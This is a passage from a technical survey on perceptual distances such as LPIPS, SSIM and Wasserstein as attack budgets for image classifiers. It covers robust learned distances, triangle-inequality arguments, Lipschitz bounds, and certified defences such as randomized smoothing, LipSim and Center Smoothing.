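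The opposite error occurs when LPIPS underrates a change and lets a visibly altered image into the budget. An attack such as LPA benefits from this error because it searches for the allowed image that most damages the classifier's performance. The human study suggests that this happens to some extent, since people noticed 27% of LPA's changes at 0.5 and 45% at 1. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, a 2026 paper that measures attacks with LPIPS and DISTS, treats a lower value only as evidence of less measured distortion, not as evidence that the change is invisible.

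### Sturdier learned distances

Ghazanfari and colleagues tried to make LPIPS more robust through adversarial training. Their version, R-LPIPS, keeps the AlexNet features and relearns only the channel weights, while an attacker perturbs one of the two distorted patches. On distortions produced by neural networks, agreement with people under an 8/255 attack rose only modestly, from 70.0% to 75.2%, and agreement without an attack barely changed. On colour distortions, R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS under the same attack.

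Croce and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole of CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet to resist L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, using two methods. FARE trains the encoder to keep an attacked image's features close to the original model's features for the unaltered image, and needs no labels. TeCoA trains the encoder to classify attacked images correctly.

The resulting distances were tested on BAPPS and on NIGHTS, whose synthetic images are larger than those in BAPPS and differ in pose, perspective, colour or the number of objects. The attacker perturbed the reference image by up to 4/255 in L-infinity. DreamSim combines three networks and was trained further on NIGHTS.

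| Distance | NIGHTS | NIGHTS under attack | BAPPS | BAPPS under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, original | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| CLIP with TeCoA, then tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

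Adversarial fine-tuning made CLIP's similarity judgments on unaltered images agree better with people's, although it usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on such images. Croce and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning pushes the network towards features that carry meaning, such as shape, and away from fragile ones.

The improvement is much larger on NIGHTS than on BAPPS, but BAPPS is closer to what an attack budget has to measure, because its patches differ in noise, blur, compression and small shifts, while NIGHTS is used to compare the content of scenes. On BAPPS, even the best of these distances agreed with people less than 30% of the time under attack, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

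The same study shows how an attack can reduce the distance between images with different content. It used each distance to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar labelled image. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 to bring an unsafe image closer to safe ones. Detection fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with the original CLIP, but only from 92.2% to 75.0% with the FARE version. With R-LPIPS, it fell from 62.6% to 35.2%. These are tests of retrieval, so they don't show how well a classifier would perform if the attacker's budget were measured with one of the new distances.

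### Testing PAT again

Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked the original PAT models on CIFAR-10, replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS in both perceptual attacks and keeping the limit at 0.5.

| Model | PPGD | LPA | PPGD with R-LPIPS | LPA with R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, own features | 13.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 26.6% | 9.8% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

They conclude that PAT is highly vulnerable to attacks limited by R-LPIPS. The models do fail, but the LPIPS and R-LPIPS limits may not be equally strict. Halving every weight in LPIPS would halve its root form, so a limit of 0.5 would allow changes twice as large in the original units. R-LPIPS training doesn't determine the scale, because a small extra network converts the distances into predicted human choices and can compensate for any rescaling. The researchers describe the altered images as indistinguishable from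 the originals, based on a few examples. A fair comparison would match the two limits by how often people notice the changes.

The re-test leaves out the L-p, spatial and recolouring attacks, on which PAT had its main success, so it gives no reason to doubt PAT's results on them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies robustness to unseen perturbations on a larger scale, with 23 kinds of perturbation and six datasets. Its adversarial attacks all use L1, L2 or L-infinity budgets, and its other perturbations are common corruptions, so it doesn't test the adversarial spatial and recolouring changes on which PAT did better than L-p training in 2020.

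The claim that LPIPS closely approximates human perception was accurate for averages over seven attacks, but later attacks changed LPIPS rankings with pixel differences of about one grey level.

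## Which defences and guarantees depend on the triangle inequality?

Mathematical guarantees often depend on the triangle inequality, but attacks and adversarial training don't, because they need only a limit that a program can compute. With D = 1 − SSIM, an argument about how far apart two classes must be still works, but with a larger constant. A bound on how fast a classifier's scores can change works only with the root distance d, because the same bound in D would force the classifier to give every image the same scores.

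### Attacks and adversarial training

An attack checks whether the current image's distance from the original is within the budget. This never requires adding distances, so the attack doesn't need the triangle inequality. Adversarial training, including perceptual adversarial training, repeats such an attack on every batch of images, so it doesn't need the inequality either. A limit on D and the matching limit on d allow the same images, so they lead to the same training problem.

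A distance can satisfy all four metric axioms and still be harder to attack under than D. The Wasserstein distance treats an image as brightness spread over the pixels and scaled to a total of 1. It measures the least work needed to turn one image into another, where work is the brightness moved times the distance it travels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) used it to set the attack budget in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. A budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel. Shifting an image slightly changes it little under this distance, although the shift can change many pixels by a large amount.

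The allowed set is convex, but finding the nearest allowed image takes a lot of computation. It requires calculating how much brightness to move from each pixel to every other, which means more than a million unknowns for one 1,024-pixel colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. Wong and colleagues therefore solve an approximate version of the problem and let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. Each projection still takes 30 to 40 iterations of about 0.02 seconds each for a batch of 100 images, and PGD needs a projection after every step. Under L-infinity, projection only requires clipping each pixel.

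At a budget of 0.1, their attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of a classifier trained against the attack fell only from 80.7% to 76%.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested the approximation on two random lists of 400 numbers that were 0.797 apart. Projecting one list to within 0.5 of the other should leave them exactly 0.5 apart, but the approximate method left them between 0.267 and 0.437 apart, depending on its settings, and so wasted part of the attacker's budget. Wu and colleagues replaced it with an exact projection that uses bisection on a single multiplier. At a budget of 0.005, the exact method reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.4%, while the approximate one left it at 65.6%. The 76% reported for adversarial training is therefore only an upper limit on that classifier's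 true accuracy under attack.

### How far apart two classes must be

Suppose a classifier should give the right answer everywhere within a distance r of each image. If a cat picture x and a dog picture y both have some image z within r, no classifier can succeed, because z would need both labels. In a metric, the triangle inequality rules this out whenever x and y are more than 2r apart:

dist(x, y) ≤ dist(x, z) + dist(z, y) ≤ 2r.

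For D, the relaxed triangle inequality with K = 2 gives D(x, y) ≤ 2 · (r + r) = 4r, so the two images must be more than 4r apart, not just 2r. In the earlier example of patches in the ratio 1 : 1.1 : 1.21, a budget of r = 0.0091 puts the middle patch in both sets, although the outer patches are almost 4r apart.

The guarantee is equally strong in D = 1 − SSIM and d = √D, because a separation of 4r in D is the same as 2√r in d. For a budget of SSIM ≥ 0.95, r is 0.05 in D, so two images with different labels need an SSIM below 0.80. Requiring a separation of only 2r in D would wrongly accept any pair with an SSIM below 0.90.

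Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, turned separation into a proof that robust and accurate classifiers can exist. Earlier researchers had suggested that robustness must cost accuracy. Yang and colleagues call a dataset r-separated if images from different classes are always at least 2r apart in some metric. They give each class i the score

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image of class i) / r,

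and choose the class with the lowest score. An image of class y has f_y = 0, and every other score is at least 2. By the triangle inequality, moving the image by at most r changes each score by at most 1. The score for y is then at most 1, and every other score is at least 1. If the separation is strictly more than 2r, there can't be a tie, so the answer stays correct.

The theorem holds for any metric, so it applies to d. It also gives the same classifier under D, because taking a square root doesn't change which class is nearest.

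To find out whether real datasets are separated, Yang and colleagues measured L-infinity distances between images with different labels.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
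| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget once a few duplicated or very noisy training images are left out. In SVHN, for example, this meant leaving out three of 73,257 images.

These measurements don't carry over to SSIM. Sharif and colleagues' pictures of two different animals had an SSIM of 0.89 (D = 0.11), but a budget of 0.95 requires an SSIM of at most 0.80. The D between each picture and an image halfway between them would be roughly a quarter of 0.11. The halfway image would probably lie within the budget of both pictures, in which case no classifier could be robust on both.

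Even where the classes are separated, the theorem doesn't provide a way to learn the classifier. The scores use the distance to every possible image of a class, but a learner has only a sample. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that for linear classifiers trained on n examples in N dimensions, ordinary error can shrink like 1/n while robust error shrinks no faster than N/n in the worst case. For CIFAR-10 images, N is 3,072. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy in the most robust methods they tested, and narrowed these gaps with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

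### From a bound on change to a safe radius

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Such a bound gives a certificate, meaning a proof that no attack within some radius can change the classifier's answer. Suppose every class score has the constant L, and the highest score leads the second highest by m. An attack at distance t can lower the first by at most Lt and raise the second by at most Lt. The answer therefore can't change while

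t < m / (2L).

With scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and L = 2 measured in d, the safe radius is 0.6/4 = 0.15. This corresponds to 0.0225 in D, so the answer stays the same for any altered image with an SSIM above 0.9775.

This calculation doesn't use the triangle inequality, so it would seem to work equally well for a bound in D. The difficulty is that no useful classifier can satisfy such a bound. Suppose |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · D(x, y) for every pair of images, and let δ = y − x:

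1. Divide the straight line from x to y into n equal steps, each of which adds δ/n to the image.
2. In each window, let m be the mean of δ and var(δ) its variance. The denominators in 1 − S1 and 1 − S2 are never less than C1 and C2, so one step has a D of at most (m²/C1 + var(δ)/C2) / n².
3. Average this bound over the windows and write it as c/n². The n steps together have a total D of at most c/n.
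4. The total change in f is at most the sum of its changes over the steps, so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ Lc/n.

This holds for every n, however large, so f(x) = f(y). A function that is Lipschitz in D therefore has the same value on every image, and a classifier built from such functions assigns every image the same class.

Brightening a flat image from 0.4 to 0.6 in one step gives a D of 0.077 and a d of 0.277. In ten equal steps, the values of D add up to only 0.0083, and in a hundred steps to 0.00083, but the values of d add up to about 0.287 however small the steps are. A Lipschitz bound in d therefore still allows the scores to vary.

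In any metric, useful Lipschitz functions are easy to find. For example, the triangle inequality makes the distance to a fixed image Lipschitz with L = 1. Yang and colleagues build the scores in their proof from such distances.

A weaker bound in D, which compares other images only with one image x, forces the gradient of f to be zero at x but doesn't force f to be constant. If the bound held around every image, the gradient would be zero everywhere and f would be constant. The Lipschitz bound must therefore use d or another suitable metric, although the resulting radius can be squared and reported in D.

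### LipSim: a certificate for the distance

Small pixel changes can make LPIPS and similar distances rank images wrongly. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduces a learned distance with a proven limit on such errors. Its network maps an image x to a unit-length feature vector f(x). Each layer is designed so that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so changing the pixels by an L2 distance of ε changes the features by at most ε. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features.

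Dividing a feature vector by its norm can break the Lipschitz bound, because it magnifies the differences between vectors with small norms. LipSim therefore adds a constant to the features to increase their norm, and abstains if the norm is still below 1. It never abstained on NIGHTS, the dataset of human judgements used in the tests.

The certificate concerns a choice between two images, x₀ and x₁: which is closer to the reference x? Let M be the difference between their distances from x. An attack δ on the reference changes M by the inner product of f(x + δ) − f(x) with f(x₀) − f(x₁). This is at most the product of the two lengths, so the choice is safe while

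‖δ‖₂ ≤ M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

The distance 1 − cosine similarity violates the triangle inequality, but this does not matter here because the bound on change uses L2 distance in pixels, which is a true metric.

LipSim was first trained to match DreamSim's features and then fine-tuned on NIGHTS. Requiring a larger margin during fine-tuning increased certified agreement with people but reduced ordinary agreement.

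| Margin in training | Agreement without an attack | Certified at L2 0.14 | Certified at L2 0.28 | Certified at L2 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

Attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow for. A version of LipSim that agreed with people 85.6% of the time still agreed 82.9% of the time under an L2 attack of size 0.5, while DreamSim fell from 96.2% to 46.3%. The true worst case lies between the certified figure and the result of the best attack. Croce and colleagues argue that LipSim's practical value is doubtful because it agrees less with people on unaltered images.

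LipSim makes the perceptual distance itself more reliable, but it doesn't certify a classifier against every image within a given perceptual distance. That would require a bound on how much the classifier's scores can change with that distance.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing offers another way to certify a classifier. The defender adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. A small attack shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the answer is safe within an L2 radius of

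σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

The certificates have a small chance of being wrong because the defender estimates p from a sample. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without noise, states that the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1% and that certifying each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network.

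The noise distribution determines which distance the certificate covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes one method based on differential privacy, a condition originally meant to protect people's records in a database. The method requires that moving the image a distance t multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^(at), for some constant a, so the logarithm of each probability is Lipschitz in that distance. If the distance were D, then by the proof above every probability would be constant, and the output would not depend on the image. This method therefore also needs d or another metric.

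Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, produced the first certificate for Wasserstein attacks. Instead of adding noise to pixel values, they move random amounts of brightness between neighbouring pixels. Any rearrangement of an image can be written as a list of such flows, and the smallest possible sum of their absolute values is the Wasserstein distance when brightness moves only along rows and columns. Moving all the brightness from the first pixel of a row to the third, for example, takes a flow of 1 across each of two boundaries, for a total of 2. A known L1 certificate for the flows therefore gives a Wasserstein certificate for the image. Allowing for diagonal moves, the safe radius is

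(σ/4) · ln(p / (1 − p)),

where σ now sets the amount of noise in the flows.

Noise in the flows also hides less of the image. In a k × k square of pixels, independent pixel noise adds k²σ² to the variance of the total brightness. Flows inside the square cancel out, so only flows across its edge contribute, adding 4kσ². For a 10 × 10 square, flow noise adds 40σ², while pixel noise adds 100σ².

| Dataset and noise | σ | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
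|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise in flows | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 |
| MNIST, noise in pixels | 0.005 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| CIFAR-10, noise in flows | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.00022 |

Each row uses the amount of noise that gave the largest median radius. On CIFAR-10, that radius covers moving about 0.02% of the brightness by one pixel, while Wu and colleagues allowed their attack 0.5%. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi found that the smoothed classifier withstood attacks about a hundred times larger than its certified radius. Part of that gap may be due to their attack, which used the approximate projection that later proved too weak. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the same kind of smoothing to time series and also reported limited success.

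### Center Smoothing and the relaxed inequality

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies models that output an image, a box or some other object instead of a class. If an attacker changes the input by no more than a set L2 distance, the certificate limits how far the output can move, measured by a chosen distance.

The method runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. The centre of that ball becomes the model's answer. Let R be the radius of a ball around the original answer that still contains more than half of the outputs after any allowed attack. The ball around the attacked answer contains at least half of the same outputs, so the two balls share at least one output. The radius of the ball around the attacked answer is at most R, because it is the smallest ball that contains at least half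 of the outputs. Both answers are therefore within R of a shared output, so by the triangle inequality they are at most 2R apart.

Finding the exact centre can take too much computation, so the program picks the output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the limit from 2R to 3R. For a face detector, the median certificate guaranteed at least 80% overlap between the attacked and original boxes (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) at every L2 budget tested, up to 0.5.

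Kumar and Goldstein note that their guarantee needs only a relaxed triangle inequality with a constant K, but the limit then becomes 2KR in the exact version and K(1 + 2K)R in the practical one. They applied their method to the image generator BigGAN and measured its output with the squared form of LPIPS. K is 2 for a squared distance, so the limit was 10R instead of 3R. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari and colleagues call the resulting bound excessively loose.

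Most of that apparent loss comes from the change of scale. The square root of this form of LPIPS is a Euclidean distance between features, so the ordinary limit of 3 times the radius applies to it. Taking the root doesn't change which output has the smallest median distance, and it replaces R with √R. The root distance is at most 3√R, and squaring gives 9R. The relaxed inequality loosens the limit only from 9R to 10R, and a defender can avoid this by working with the root. The same reasoning applies to D and d.

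The certificate still covers attacks limited by L2 distance in the input, and the perceptual distance applies only to the output. Kumar and Goldstein leave for future work the case where a perceptual distance limits the attack.

### Certificates under SSIM

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no certificate for classifiers attacked under an SSIM or LPIPS budget, though one may exist. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) provides a related certificate for perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints used to recognise copies of an image, but it gives the safe radius in L2 rather than in SSIM or LPIPS.

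An L2 certificate can't simply be converted into an SSIM certificate, because an SSIM budget allows large L2 changes. Drawing a black-and-white square on a flat image, as in the earlier example, keeps SSIM above 0.95. If the image is mid-grey, each of the square's 1,600 pixels changes by 0.5, so the L2 distance is 20. The certified radii in the LipSim table are all below 0.5.

Another common method calculates the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take, then carries those ranges through the network layer by layer. Wong and colleagues point out that this is useless for Wasserstein attacks, since an attacker can empty or fill any single pixel while changing the Wasserstein distance only slightly. Averaged SSIM has the same problem. In a 224 × 224 image, one pixel affects so few windows that changing it adds less than 0.005 to the average D. Any pixel can therefore take any value under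 a budget of 0.05, and the ranges contain no information about the attack.

For a very simple classifier, the kernel proof does give an exact SSIM certificate. Suppose the classifier compares an image x with two stored images, a and b, and chooses the one with the higher SSIM. SSIM is an inner product of feature lists, so the calculation used for LipSim applies without change. The answer is safe while the attack's distance from x, measured in d, is below

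(SSIM(x, a) − SSIM(x, b)) / (2 · d(a, b)).

If x has an SSIM of 0.9 with a and 0.4 with b, and a and b have an SSIM of 0.3 with each other, the safe radius is 0.299. No altered image whose SSIM with x is above 0.911 can then change the answer. The same method works for a classifier that uses a weighted sum of SSIM values over many stored images. Such a classifier would probably do badly on photographs, because a small shift of an object can lower SSIM sharply. A practical certificate would need a far more accurate classifier whose scores still have a small Lipschitz constant in d.
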